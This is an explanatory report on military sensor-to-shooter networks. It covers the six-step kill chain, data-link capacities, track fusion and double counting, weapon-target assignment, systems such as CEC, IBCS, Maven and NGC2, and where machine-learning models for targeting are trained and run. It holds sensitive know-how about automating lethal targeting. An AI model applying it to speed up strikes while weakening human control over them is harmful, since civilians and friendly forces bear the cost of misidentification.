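# Sensor-to-shooter networks in multi-domain operations and the role of decentralised machine learning

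## Sensors, weapons and the decisions between them

A sensor-to-shooter network connects the instruments that detect targets, such as satellites, drones and radars, with the weapons that can strike them. A shooter is any unit with a weapon, such as a rocket battery, aircraft or warship. Lookouts have long reported targets to gunners. The newer aim is to link sensors and weapons across a whole armed force, so that a satellite image can reach an army's rockets within minutes, even though the satellite and the rockets belong to different services with different radios and commanders.

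Military planners divide warfare into five domains: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace (computer networks and the data on them). In multi-domain operations, forces in these domains act together, and a sensor in one domain can provide targeting data for a weapon in another. Proponents usually emphasise speed. But between the detection and the shot, people or machines have to decide whether the object is, for example, a launcher, whether it belongs to the enemy, whether it is still there, whether an attack would be lawful and which weapons can reach it. A faster network helps only if it lets them make these decisions sooner without making them less well.

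### One launcher, six steps

The US military divides the work of finding and attacking a target into six steps, known as the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (November 2021) describes them in detail, and the *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026) still lists that publication as current. Doctrine is official guidance on how a force ought to fight, so it is useful for learning who should decide what, but it doesn't show how long the decisions take. The US Air Force wrote the publication for the staff of an air headquarters, but the steps also apply when a satellite detects a truck-mounted missile launcher and army rockets destroy it.

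The satellite can *find* the launcher only if it is pointed at the right place. It is pointed there because a commander set priorities beforehand and the staff worked out which roads and woods were worth watching. One image shows a long vehicle at the edge of some trees. An analyst, or a program that recognises launchers, flags it only as an object that deserves a second look.

The second look is the *fix*. Staff turn other sensors on the vehicle, perhaps diverting a drone from another task. The commander may have to approve that diversion, though the staff on duty can often do so themselves. They want to positively identify the vehicle, locate it precisely enough for a weapon, and estimate how long it will stay put.

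The staff then have to track the launcher. A *track* is an estimate of one object's position, movement and identity, which software keeps updating from sensor reports. Each report improves the estimate, which becomes less reliable in the gaps between reports. If the launcher drives into a wood and a similar vehicle comes out on the far side, software can suggest that they are the same vehicle, and an operator can overrule it. If nobody can tell, the staff return to the fix stage, and sometimes to the find stage.

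The *target* step begins with a target nomination, a proposal from a person or a machine to attack a particular object, in this case the vehicle. Staff check the proposal against the law of war, the rules of engagement (the force's own limits on when it may fire) and the list of protected places such as hospitals. They estimate the harm to civilians nearby, choose a weapon, and make sure no friendly aircraft will be in the rockets' path. A commander with the authority then approves or refuses the attack. The US Air Force warns that this can be the longest of the six steps because so many requirements have to be met. Better sensors do not shorten the wait for legal review.

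To *engage*, headquarters sends the order to the rocket battery, whose crew must receive and understand it before firing. Somebody also confirms once more that the vehicle is hostile. To *assess* the strike, sensors return to the spot and analysts judge whether the launcher is destroyed and whether to recommend another attack. This can be difficult. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) reports that after NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, experts had to visit the sites to learn whether aircraft had hit real vehicles or decoys, and whether the Serbs had dragged the wrecks away.

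Sometimes one machine does nearly all of this. An armed drone that spots the launcher can find and fix it almost at once, and may need no lengthy coordination before it fires. Networks are useful in the harder case, where the only unit able to hit the target cannot see it and has to rely on another unit's sensors.

The US Air Force's advice for going faster is mostly about organisation rather than equipment. It recommends doing the steps in parallel where possible, keeping weapons on call, and giving the authority to engage to whichever command post has the best picture and a direct line to the weapon's crew. Above all, it recommends settling priorities and acceptable risks before any target appears. These measures move decisions earlier or further down the hierarchy rather than removing them. For example, a commander who authorises crews in the morning to strike any launcher in a certain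 valley has already made part of the decision to strike one that appears in the afternoon, without having seen it.

According to the same doctrine, compressing a decision leaves less time to coordinate. The risks it lists include fire on friendly troops, harm to civilians, two units attacking the same target, and a poorly chosen weapon. Commanders are to weigh these against the danger of letting the target go. The Air Force gives no figures for the trade-off between time saved and added risk, so commanders must rely on judgement.

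### The enemy's clock

The kill chain describes one side's work on one target and leaves out what the enemy is doing. To include the enemy, officers usually use the observe-orient-decide-act loop, which John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, developed in briefings from the 1970s onwards. Each side observes what is happening, orients itself (interprets what it sees using its experience and expectations), decides, acts, and then observes the result. A side that completes the loop sooner leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that has already passed.

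The launcher's crew have their own loop, in which they listen for drones, choose their moment, fire and drive off. How fast a kill chain needs to be therefore depends on how fast the crew are. If they need ten minutes to fire and pack up, a strike that arrives in eleven is too late, one that arrives in nine may be enough, and one that arrives in three gains little more against that crew. Boyd put great weight on orientation, which is where haste does the most damage. If staff have mistaken a lorry for a launcher, a faster network only speeds up the strike on the lorry.

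### From Soviet theory to American doctrine

The idea that sensors, computers and precise weapons might together change war took hold on both sides of the Cold War in the 1970s. In the 1973 October War, Arab and Israeli forces lost more armour and artillery than the US Army kept in Europe, according to War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy*. General William DePuy, who ran the Army's training and doctrine, studied the fighting and wrote in 1974: "What can be seen, can be hit. What can be hit can be killed."

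The Americans were building much of the technology, but Soviet officers supplied the theory. *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* (Watts, 2011), a study for the Washington think tank CSBA, dates their discussion of a new military revolution to the mid-1970s. They expected it to come from combining precision munitions, wide-area sensors and computerised command in what they called a reconnaissance-strike complex. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, predicted that such technologies would make conventional weapons at least ten times as destructive. The foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002) describes how the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition, picked up the Soviet writings in the mid to late 1970s. Krepinevich, then an Army officer, wrote the assessment itself in 1992 to explore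 whether the Soviets had been right.

By then the 1991 Gulf War had shown how hard it was to destroy mobile targets from the air. Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from trucks that came out of hiding, launched and drove away. Coalition aircraft hunted them for weeks, but even crews who saw the flash of a launch usually could not find the truck. A survey of the air campaign that the Air Force commissioned afterwards found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. The coalition had sensors and bombs, but no way to get from detecting a launcher to striking it before the truck moved.

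The six-step phrase developed over the following years. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, predicted in 1996 that within the first quarter of the new century American forces would be able to "find, fix or track, and target" any moving object on the planet. Those verbs became an unofficial Air Force slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later. During the Kosovo war, headquarters could redirect a U-2 spy plane in flight, send its pictures to California for analysis and on to a command centre in Italy for a decision on whether to strike, and then pass the target to an aircraft already circling nearby. At best this took 12 minutes. General John Jumper, who ran Air Combat Command, wanted "single-digit minutes" from the order to scan an area until bombs hit the target. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because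 it is unclear whether the 12 minutes include the attack itself, and the 12 minutes are a best case quoted by an enthusiast, not an average. Even in that time, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 8 kilometres. If nobody has tracked it, it could be anywhere in a circle of some 200 square kilometres.

Jumper complained that the services had put great effort into gathering pictures and too little into using them, saying that "no target ever died in the collection process". Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka had already named the remedy network-centric warfare in 1998. They argued that a force gains more by connecting its sensors, commanders and weapons than by perfecting each ship or aircraft separately.

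Multi-domain operations applied that argument to stronger opponents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the US Army set out the concept in December 2018, after the national defence strategy had shifted its focus from violent extremists to Russia and China. Both have layered defences of long-range missiles, artillery and air-defence systems meant to keep American forces at a distance. The Army proposes to break into these defences, take them apart and exploit the gap, with support from every domain, and it is creating five theatre-level task forces to coordinate the attacks. Stenson's *US Army Training and Doctrine Command updates Army capstone doctrine* (2022) reported that a new field manual made multi-domain operations the Army's operational concept in October 2022. NATO's own version, defined in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Multi-Domain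 Operations and Digital Transformation* (2025), also includes non-military activities and promises results "at the speed of relevance". Programmes that put these ideas into practice include CJADC2, the American effort to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all services and of allies, and the Maven targeting software.

Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service say that nearly every multi-domain operation assumes connections that will hold up in combat, which they call technological overconfidence. The Army answers that it is not relying on technology alone to cope with broken and intermittent links, and that its wargames against major powers already assume them, though this is its own account of those games. Both sides expect the enemy to attack the network, which raises the question of what forward units can do and learn when it is down.

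### What a machine learns, and where

Much of the software in these networks relies on machine learning. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, engineers show the model many labelled images, some of launchers and some of lorries, and a procedure adjusts the parameters until the model mostly tells the two apart. Inference is the use of the trained model on a new image, as when the program flags a vehicle in the satellite picture.

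The engagement cycle and the model-update cycle run at different speeds. In the engagement cycle, which lasts from seconds to hours, a force finds, approves and strikes one target. In the slower model-update cycle, people gather and label new data, retrain the model, test it and send it out. Problems in the model-update cycle can affect engagements. If the enemy changes the camouflage on its launchers, for example, last year's model starts to miss them, and analysts have to search by eye again.

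In *Federated Machine Learning for Multi-Domain Operations at the Tactical Edge*, Cirincione and Verma (2019), of the US Army Research Laboratory and IBM, expect forces to meet situations so new that existing training data quickly lose their value. They also expect the data that units collect in the field to be noisy, incomplete and sometimes planted by the enemy. At the tactical edge, where forward units and vehicles have little computing power and poor communications, the links may have too little bandwidth to send all the data to one place for retraining. Secrecy rules or an ally's reluctance to share data may also prevent this.

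Decentralised learning is a way round this obstacle. Each unit trains its own copy of the model on its own images and shares only the resulting changes to the parameters. In federated learning, the best-known form, one computer or unit, the aggregator, combines the changes into a single shared model, most simply by federated averaging, and sends it back to every unit. In serverless forms, the units exchange changes directly with one another. In both cases the images stay with the unit that holds them, and a brigade that has never seen the new camouflage can benefit from one that has. Cirincione and Verma use a scenario and a list of open research questions to argue that the method fits this setting, but they do not yet prove it.

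Soldiers and computer scientists use the word "decentralised" for three largely unrelated arrangements, which causes confusion. The first, decentralised command, concerns how people share authority. The US Air Force describes its own approach as centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution: one commander keeps overall responsibility, dispersed headquarters share the planning and coordination, and subordinates are free to decide how to carry out the mission. The second concerns the hardware on which a model runs. A model that recognises launchers may run on the drone itself, or in a distant data centre to which the drone must send its pictures. The third, decentralised learning, concerns only where the model is trained.

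Any of these can occur without the others. A drone may carry a model that a contractor trained in one building on one set of images, and still need a general's permission before anyone fires. Twenty units might train a model jointly and then run it only at headquarters. So a drone that recognises launchers with its radio switched off shows that inference works at the edge, but provides no evidence about decentralised learning.

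### Where the person stands

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets and nobody can intervene. For the launcher, an officer must approve the rocket launch in the first case, has perhaps half a minute to stop it in the second, and learns of it only afterwards in the third.

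These labels describe a person's formal position, but not how much they know or how much time they have to think. In 2000, Jumper imagined a computer that would work out which aircraft and weapons to send, reach about 90 per cent certainty, and then prompt the planner, "Do you want to do this or not?" That planner is in the loop, but whether they are deciding anything depends on what else is on the screen and whether refusing is ever practical.

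The label also applies to only one decision, usually the approval in the target step. Before that, software may already have chosen which of ten thousand vehicles an analyst would see. An officer who can reject a bad nomination still cannot consider a valid target that the software left out, and may not be able to tell why the model favoured one vehicle over another. This may be harder still if the model's parameters were learned from the private data of twenty units.

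Decentralised learning takes place in the slow cycle, before the launcher appears. It could shorten the engagement only indirectly, for instance if a better recogniser made a second drone flight unnecessary, and it has no obvious way to speed up a commander's approval or a rocket's flight. Which of the six steps could it make faster, and how much would that reduce human control over the strike?

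## How the main designs carry data from sensor to weapon

Several programmes work towards CJADC2, the American effort to connect all the services' sensors and weapons. The Army's is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Navy's is Project Overmatch, and the Air Force's began as the Advanced Battle Management System. The Maven Smart System serves headquarters of every service. Older networks for shooting down aircraft and missiles already connect some of these sensors and weapons.

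These systems differ mainly in what they send. Some pass every radar measurement to every ship. Others gather reports on one platform, where staff choose targets. Others let headquarters at every level read from a shared data store. The choice affects how much radio capacity a force needs, what a unit can still do after the enemy cuts its links, and where a machine-learning model can run.

### From detection to message

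A radar's computer records a detection whenever an echo exceeds a set strength. The detection contains little more than a distance, a direction and a time. Bath (2002), in *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking*, points out that detections are usually anonymous because one echo looks much like another, so the computer has to judge mostly from position which echoes come from the same object. A camera's detections come from a recognition model, which marks a shape in the image and gives it a label, such as "launcher", and a score.

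The computer then packs the result into a message. Link 16, the data link that many NATO aircraft and warships use, has a catalogue of numbered message formats. A J3.2 message reports an aircraft's track, a J3.5 message reports a track on land, and a J12.0 message assigns a mission. Fixed fields keep the messages short and let the receiving computer use them without anyone retyping them. Systems with different formats need a gateway, a computer that translates between them. According to *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War* (Osborn, 2026), the American services have been building gateways for years, often as small boxes for use near the front. A gateway can only translate information that both formats have fields for. If one format lacks a field for the uncertainty of a position, the receiver gets the position without its uncertainty.

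Tactical data links are slow by civilian standards. Link 11, which navies have used since the Cold War, carries 1,364 or 2,250 bits per second. Its successor, Link 22, reaches about 12,700 on a UHF channel. Link 16 carries roughly 30,000 to 115,000 bits per second in its ordinary modes, depending on how much protection against errors and jamming the users give up, and all the units on one net share that capacity. In the fastest of these modes, a 300-bit track message takes under three milliseconds to send, but a 5-megabyte photograph would take almost six minutes, so units send a short message about the launcher and keep the photograph.

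Bath estimates the load on the network by multiplying the number of tracks by the bits in each message and the update rate. A thousand tracks at only 300 bits each, updated every two seconds, need 150,000 bits per second, more than a Link 16 net carries in those modes. Updating every 12 seconds cuts the load to 25,000 bits per second, but the receiver must then extrapolate each object's position for longer. For a radar that measures every two seconds, the longest gap grows from 2 seconds to 14, and Bath calculates that the uncertainty about a manoeuvring aircraft grows three to five times. Lost messages have a similar effect, and Bath concludes that if more than about 0.1 to 1 per cent go missing, the radios rather than the radars limit the quality of the track.

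When a sensor's radio cannot reach the weapon directly, other units relay the message. *On the Role of 5G and Beyond Sidelink Communication in Multi-Hop Tactical Networks* (Thornton, Allen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of finding a route. Radios can broadcast their presence regularly, so that each keeps a map of the network and can switch to another route at once, but the broadcasts use up capacity. Or they can search for a route only when there is a message to send, which saves capacity but delays the first message.

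### From many reports to one track

Software turns detections into a track by repeating three operations. It decides which detections belong together, estimates the object's position and speed from them, and predicts where the object will be at the next look. When a new measurement arrives, the software moves its prediction part of the way towards it:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

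Suppose the software expects the launcher 1,000 metres along a road and a drone reports it at 1,060. With a gain of 0.3, the software moves its estimate 30% of the way towards the drone's report, to 1,018 metres. A low gain smooths out measurement errors but reacts late when the driver turns off, whereas a high gain reacts sooner but lets more of the error into the estimate. The best-known method for setting the gain is the Kalman filter, which weighs the uncertainty of the prediction against that of the measurement.

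The software also keeps a region that should contain the object with, say, 99 per cent probability. The region grows between measurements and shrinks with each new one. The software treats any detection close enough to the region as a candidate for that track.

Mistakes in matching detections to tracks can kill people. If two vehicles pass close together, the software may exchange their detections, which engineers call a track swap. The track labelled "hostile" then follows the wrong vehicle, and a battery may fire at it. A stricter matching rule can reduce swaps, but the software then tends to split one vehicle into two tracks. Two batteries may fire at that vehicle, and operators who know there is only one stop trusting the screen.

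A second radar in a different place can shrink the uncertainty in an object's position by a factor of ten or more. Bath notes that a modern radar can measure distance to within about 6 metres but measures direction much less precisely, so the region where the object might be is thin in one dimension and wide in the others. A radar looking from another angle has a region that is thin in a different dimension, and the object must lie where the two overlap. This improvement requires the units to align their radars accurately and know the shape of each region.

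Units can share either their measurements or their finished tracks. In Bath's comparison, sharing measurements worked better for targets that can manoeuvre. Two identical radars that pool their measurements double the update rate and quarter the error caused by late reaction. If they pool tracks instead, each track still reacts as slowly as before. Measurements also make shorter messages, because a full measurement takes 6 numbers and a full track takes 33. In Link 11 and Link 16, the units agree on which of them has the best track, and only that unit transmits it. This saves capacity but discards the other units' data.

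### One report counted twice

Another problem with sharing finished tracks is that, although the errors of two separate radars are usually independent, the errors in tracks from units that have already exchanged data are not, because those tracks are based partly on the same evidence.

Take two independent estimates of the launcher's position along the road, each with a typical error of 10 metres. The variance, the square of that error, is 100 for each. The rule for combining independent estimates is

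1/V = 1/V₁ + 1/V₂

which gives a variance of 50 and a typical error of about 7 metres. Two observers have looked, so the gain is real.

Now suppose a drone reports the launcher to a brigade, the brigade passes its track to the division, and the division sends it back as its own. If the brigade's software treats the returned track as an independent observation, the stated error again falls from 10 metres to 7. After ten such returns it falls to 3. No sensor has observed the launcher again, so it is just as likely as before to be 10 metres from where the software puts it.

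*Analysis of Set-theoretic and Stochastic Models for Fusion under Unknown Correlations* (Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues) shows how the variance of a combined estimate depends on r, the correlation between the errors of the two original estimates. If both have variance V, the formula reduces to V(1 + r)/2. Combining them halves the variance when the errors are independent (r = 0), but reduces it by only a quarter when r = 0.5. As r approaches 1, the second estimate adds almost nothing. In a large network with many relay routes, the software often cannot determine r.

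Engineers call the result rumour propagation or data incest. According to *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019), units that fail to account for shared information eventually hold overconfident and wrong beliefs across the whole network. An overconfident track has too small an uncertainty region, so the software may reject the next genuine detection as a different vehicle. Staff may also choose a weapon that needs a more accurate location than they have. The same problem affects identification. If three headquarters label a vehicle "launcher" from a single image, an officer reading the list may mistake the labels for three independent sightings.

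One remedy is to record where every piece of information came from and remove the shared part before combining. That gives exact answers, but each unit has to keep track of the ancestry of everything it has sent and received. The usual alternative is covariance intersection, which gives the two estimates weights that add up to one:

1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

With the brigade's two tracks, the variance stays at 100 whatever the weight, so the echo does no harm. Unfortunately, it also stays at 100 when two different drones have seen the launcher. In one dimension, the method as normally set keeps whichever estimate has the smaller stated error. Reinhardt and colleagues object that one wrong report with a small stated error can then outweigh many sound reports with larger ones. The method does better in two or three dimensions, where estimates that are accurate in different directions can still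 improve each other.

Sharing measurements avoids much of the difficulty. If every measurement includes its origin and time, the software can use it once and discard the copies.

### From track to fire order

A target nomination usually carries the track's position, its label and the evidence. Software can sort nominations by the commander's priorities and then look for weapons. It discards weapons that are out of range, would arrive after the target is likely to have left, or need a more precise position than the track provides.

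When there are several targets, the best weapon for one may be more useful against another. Suppose battery A has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the launcher and a 70 per cent chance of destroying a radar, while battery B's chances are 60 and 10 per cent. Sending A against the launcher and B against the radar would destroy 0.9 targets on average. Swapping them raises the average to 1.3. A computer can quickly solve much larger versions of this problem, but the quality of the answer depends on the accuracy of the percentages and on the value somebody has assigned to each target.

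Software can do some of the checks before approval by looking up stored data. It can compare a rocket's arc with the blocks of airspace that aircraft are using, and the target's position with a list of hospitals, but it will miss any hospital that nobody has entered. Deciding whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive requires judgement. After approval, the fire order goes out as another formatted message giving the place, the ammunition, the number of rounds and the time, and the battery's computer calculates how to aim.

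### Sharing measurements: CEC and IBCS

The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) was developed to defend ships against sea-skimming missiles, which leave a crew no time for a long list of checks. Engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory conceived it in the early 1970s, and the laboratory's *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995) describes the design. Each ship sends its radars' measurements of distance, bearing and elevation to all the others. Every ship then runs the same tracking software on the same measurements, so they all build the same picture without relying on a central ship.

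The data must arrive quickly and intact enough for a weapon system to use them as if they came from its own sensors, even when they are sent from 30 to 40 miles away. CEC therefore uses its own radios. A steerable antenna of about 1,000 elements exchanges data with one other unit at a time in very short bursts. Atomic clocks keep the units synchronised to within microseconds, and each unit calculates the same timetable of which units exchange data and when. The laboratory, which is not a neutral judge because it designed the system, rates it as several orders of magnitude more capable than conventional data links in nearly every respect.

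If a ship's radar loses an incoming missile, the track continues on the other ships' measurements. If the radar has not found the missile yet, the network gives it the missile's position, and one look at full power may be enough to find it. A ship can also fire at a target that its own radar never detects, and guide the interceptor on another ship's data. When a link breaks, the units notify one another, and all of them recalculate the timetable and route data around the gap without an operator. A ship that loses every link falls back on its own radar and missiles.

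The network also distributes rules. An operator at one console can enter the logic that every ship uses to classify a target, based on the target's speed, its position relative to borders and airways, and its reply to an electronic challenge. Another set of rules can generate recommendations to engage. People therefore make much of the judgement before the missile appears, and a badly written rule would affect every ship at once. The 1995 design does all of this with statistical filtering and hand-written logic, and contains no machine learning.

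More than 140 ships, aircraft and Marine units use CEC, according to an introductory note to the 2018 reprint of Bath's article. The Navy plans a successor that will connect more units and extend to surface and electronic warfare, according to *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, a report from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E).

The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) does something similar on land. Launchers in an older Patriot battery depended on that battery's own radar. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* describes interface kits that connect Patriot launchers and two types of radar to a common fire-control network, which soldiers run from engagement operations centres. According to Breaking Defense (2020), IBCS combines the radars' data into a single track and passes it to the launcher best able to fire. Published accounts of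 IBCS are vaguer than those of CEC about how much processing each radar does before sending its data.

IBCS also depends more on particular vehicles and shelters. Pierce (2025), in *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*, calls the operations centre the main processing and communication component, so losing it would matter more than losing one ship's processor. The network's relays offer alternative paths. In the 2020 test, jamming shut down one of seven relays, and the network routed around it to connect ten elements over 50 kilometres. In November 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Defense, soldiers ordered a launch over satellite links instead of the fire-control network.

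The Navy's and Army's networks can also connect. CSIS's *In IBCS Test, Patriot, F-35s Intercept Cruise Missile Target* describes a 2021 trial in which IBCS took data from Army radars, Air Force fighters and a Marine radar, and connected to CEC. Shephard's *Northrop Grumman pushing ahead with smaller Integrated Battle Command System* reported in September 2026 that the manufacturer wanted to improve the system's AI, but did not specify which component runs it.

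### A central platform: Maven

Maven handles the slower work of finding targets on land. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to recognise objects in images, and the software company Palantir now builds the much broader Maven Smart System. Staff use it to combine intelligence from many sources, pick targets and plan strikes. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the software has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. More than 100,000 people now use it, twice as many as in January, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

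One of the more detailed descriptions of how Maven works comes from the Chinese military, in 中国军网's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (roughly, "The US military uses Maven to drive its intelligent transformation", October 2026). By this account, Maven aligns reports in time and place, removes duplicates and resolves contradictions. It then marks likely command posts, air-defence sites and launch positions, ranks them as threats, and proposes units to strike them within limits on damage to nearby people and buildings. The outline fits what American officials have said, but the details deserve some caution because the authors are outsiders relying partly on foreign press reports.

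Removing duplicates is harder in Maven than in CEC. A radar measurement has an exact time and a known source, but Maven also handles items such as analysts' notes, satellite images and reports from allies, any of which may derive from another. The software can discount a repeated report only if somebody has kept a record of its origin.

If jamming cuts off a forward unit, headquarters continues with its other sources, but the unit's last reports become outdated. The unit cannot send new sightings to the platform or receive new targets from it, although it can still see what its own equipment shows. The Chinese authors add that storing secret data in one place creates a security risk, and that jamming, urban cover and camouflage make recognition less accurate. At the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the department wants computing power "containerized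 at the edge", meaning portable servers near the fighting. These would let more of the software keep running when contact is lost, but Mazol presented them as something still to be funded.

American officials describe a central process for producing the models. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said, "We're developing those algorithms, we're pushing them out." Mazol complained that the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres, and asked Congress for money to build secure ones. Decentralised learning would be another response to the difficulty of gathering secret data.

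### A shared data layer: NGC2

The US Army used to have separate systems for artillery, supplies and airspace, each with its own data. Under NGC2, the separate programs read from and write to a shared data layer. A scout could record a launcher once, and the artillery program, the airspace program and the commander's map would all use that record. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) lists four layers in NGC2: transport (the radios and satellite links), infrastructure (the computers), data and applications. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports $93.6 million in contracts for the applications alone.

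The US Army wants every level, from the individual soldier to a corps of tens of thousands, to run modern applications and AI, according to its own account on DVIDS, the military's media service. Units connect through private 5G networks, satellites and ground links, so that they can stay connected if one is jammed. They also have servers near the front to process data. In principle, a battalion with no outside link could keep running a recognition model on its own drone images.

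To do so, it needs its own copy of the data, and copies diverge while the links are down. The battalion may mark the launcher as destroyed while the division still lists it as a target. When they reconnect, the software has to determine which record is newer, whether two tracks show the same vehicle, and whether a report from the division is new or repeats the battalion's own sighting. These are the problems of association and double counting again, and the Army's public accounts leave out how NGC2 solves them.

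An ordinary 5G network needs base stations, which the enemy can find and destroy. Thornton and colleagues examine direct radio contact between devices as an alternative, but in 2023 the 5G standards did not yet include relaying across several devices. NGC2 is also at an early stage. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tried it in the desert in July 2026, called it "functional but not optimized". In September, III Armored Corps was receiving only the two lower layers, while I Corps was to adopt the whole system, starting with software in October.

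### Ukraine, Britain, NATO and China

Ukraine's Delta grew out of work by volunteers and soldiers rather than a large weapons programme. It is a shared map that shows drone video, intelligence and observers' reports on ordinary computers, tablets and phones. The government formally adopted it in February 2023 and allowed its cloud servers to be located abroad, out of reach of most Russian missiles. Like Maven, Delta depends on communication links, because units must be able to reach its servers, but it needs much less specialised equipment. Related software recognises vehicles in the video that crews stream into the system.

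The British government announced its digital targeting web in May 2025, when it was still mostly a plan, with more than £1 billion in funding and a target date of 2027. The web is meant to connect existing and future systems, so that a ship or satellite can find a target and an aircraft, drone or cyber unit can attack it. The announcement did not include a technical layout, so it is unclear how centralised the web will be.

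In March 2025 NATO's communications agency completed the purchase of a ready-made platform, a version of Maven, for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that directs the alliance's military operations. The platform has to serve 32 countries that do not share everything with one another. The Chinese article identifies the allies' laws on control of their own data as a weak point in sharing across borders. Cirincione and Verma expect federated learning to help in these conditions.

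Chinese multi-domain precision warfare is an operational concept rather than a product. According to the Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military power, it would use a command network with big data and AI to find weak points in the American system of operations, and combine forces from several domains to strike them. The American programmes mostly aim to pass any target to the best available weapon, while the Chinese concept puts more weight on choosing targets whose loss would disable the rest, such as the command posts and communications that hold a network like CJADC2 together. This account is an American reading of Chinese writings and gives little idea of what China has built.

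### Where the models run and where they learn

The published descriptions give more detail on where models run than on where they learn.

| System | Where models run | What is public about training |
|---|---|---|
| CEC | No learned models in the 1995 design | Does not arise in that design |
| IBCS | Some AI, location unclear | No details |
| Maven | On the platform; portable servers planned | Central development, then distribution to users |
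| NGC2 | At every level, including forward units | No details |
| Delta | In software that analyses drone video | No details of training across units |
| British targeting web | AI planned, layout unclear | No details |
| NATO's Maven | At Allied Command Operations | No details of training across allies |
| Chinese concept | In the command network, as a stated aim | No details |

None of these accounts describes several units jointly training a model. This is only weak evidence that nobody does it, because armed forces have good reason to keep their training methods secret and press releases seldom cover them.

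Thornton and colleagues propose federated and decentralised learning for tactical networks, mainly to allocate radio capacity and choose routes, and not to recognise targets. A model that learned from many units' experience of jamming might help the launcher's position arrive sooner, but it would not help determine whether the vehicle is a launcher.

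## Models of where the time goes

A faster radio or recognition model can save at most the time its step took. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 minutes pass between a satellite detecting a launcher and a rocket landing. Transferring data takes 4 minutes, identifying the vehicle 6, matching a weapon to it 3, approval 5 and the rocket's flight 2. The sensor-to-shooter time, which ends when the battery fires, is 18 minutes. A new model that identifies vehicles ten times faster cuts the 6 minutes to 0.6 and the total to 14.6, a saving of 27 per cent, while one that identified them instantly would cut the total to 14.

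Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a share s of the total and becomes k times faster, then

new total = old total × (1 − s + s/k)

Here s is 0.3 and k is 10, so the bracket comes to 0.73.

The law assumes that the steps follow one another. When they overlap, the slowest path determines the total time. If staff look for a weapon while the lawyers and the commander work on the approval, the 3 minutes of matching fall within the 5 minutes of approval, and the engagement takes 17 minutes. Faster weapon-matching software would then save no time.

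### Waiting for the slowest sensor

A commander who wants several sensors to agree before acting has to wait for the slowest of them. Monzon Baeza (2026), in *Decision Age*, works out how old the evidence is by the time such a rule lets a decision through. If n sensors each report every P seconds with a delay of d, and the rule needs k of them, the average age is

d + P × k/(n + 1)

Suppose six sensors each report every 10 seconds with a delay of 1 second. If any one of them is enough, the evidence is 2.4 seconds old on average. If all six must agree, it is 9.6 seconds old. Adding more sensors lowers this average age in the first case and raises it in the second.

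Monzon Baeza also simulates six different sensors watching the approach to a port, with a rule that requires evidence from five of them. The evidence is 4.2 seconds old on average. Communications account for 13 per cent of that age, the gaps between each sensor's observations for 45 per cent, and the requirement for corroboration for 42 per cent. These shares depend on the set-up, which does not represent any operational system. If the communication delays are ten times longer, their share rises to 48 per cent. Still, the example shows how a force could spend heavily on better radios and gain only about half a second. Accepting evidence from any single sensor would cut the average age to 0.75 seconds, but designers require corroboration to limit false alarms.

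Faster sensors may be as important to protect as the slowest ones. In the simulation, the two cameras together determined the timing of only 2 per cent of decisions. But if one camera fails, the average age rises to 7.1 seconds, because the rule must then wait for every remaining sensor.

### What a saved minute is worth

*Modeling Kill Chains Probabilistically* (2020) uses probability distributions for the length of the kill chain and for how long the target stays vulnerable. Planners often compare a single figure for each and conclude that they can or cannot hit the target. Suppose a launcher's crew stay put for 12 minutes on average and a strike takes 10. Comparing these averages implies that the strike always succeeds, but if both times vary independently along a bell curve, with standard deviations of 4 and 3 minutes respectively, the strike has only about a 66 per cent chance of arriving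 in time. Cutting the average strike time to 8 minutes raises that to 79 per cent, and further cuts to 6 and 4 minutes raise it to 88 and 95 per cent, so each two minutes saved adds less than the last.

These percentages assume that the vehicle is a launcher. *Optimizing the air-to-ground kill chain for time-sensitive targets* (Bloye, 2009) measures effectiveness by the time to kill, which does not by itself show whether the strike hit the right vehicle. *Modeling Cognitive and Tactical Aspects in Hunter-Killer Missions* (Berman, 2006) includes identification. Berman, then a major in the Israeli Air Force, modelled operators of armed aircraft who must separate valuable targets from worthless ones before a time window closes. The chance of a correct classification rises with the time spent and then levels off, and stress can affect the operator. One scenario, about rocket launchers that fire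 and hide, compares a window of one minute with one of 27 seconds. Unlike a model of speed alone, this kind of model lets planners look for the point where further looking is no longer worth the time.

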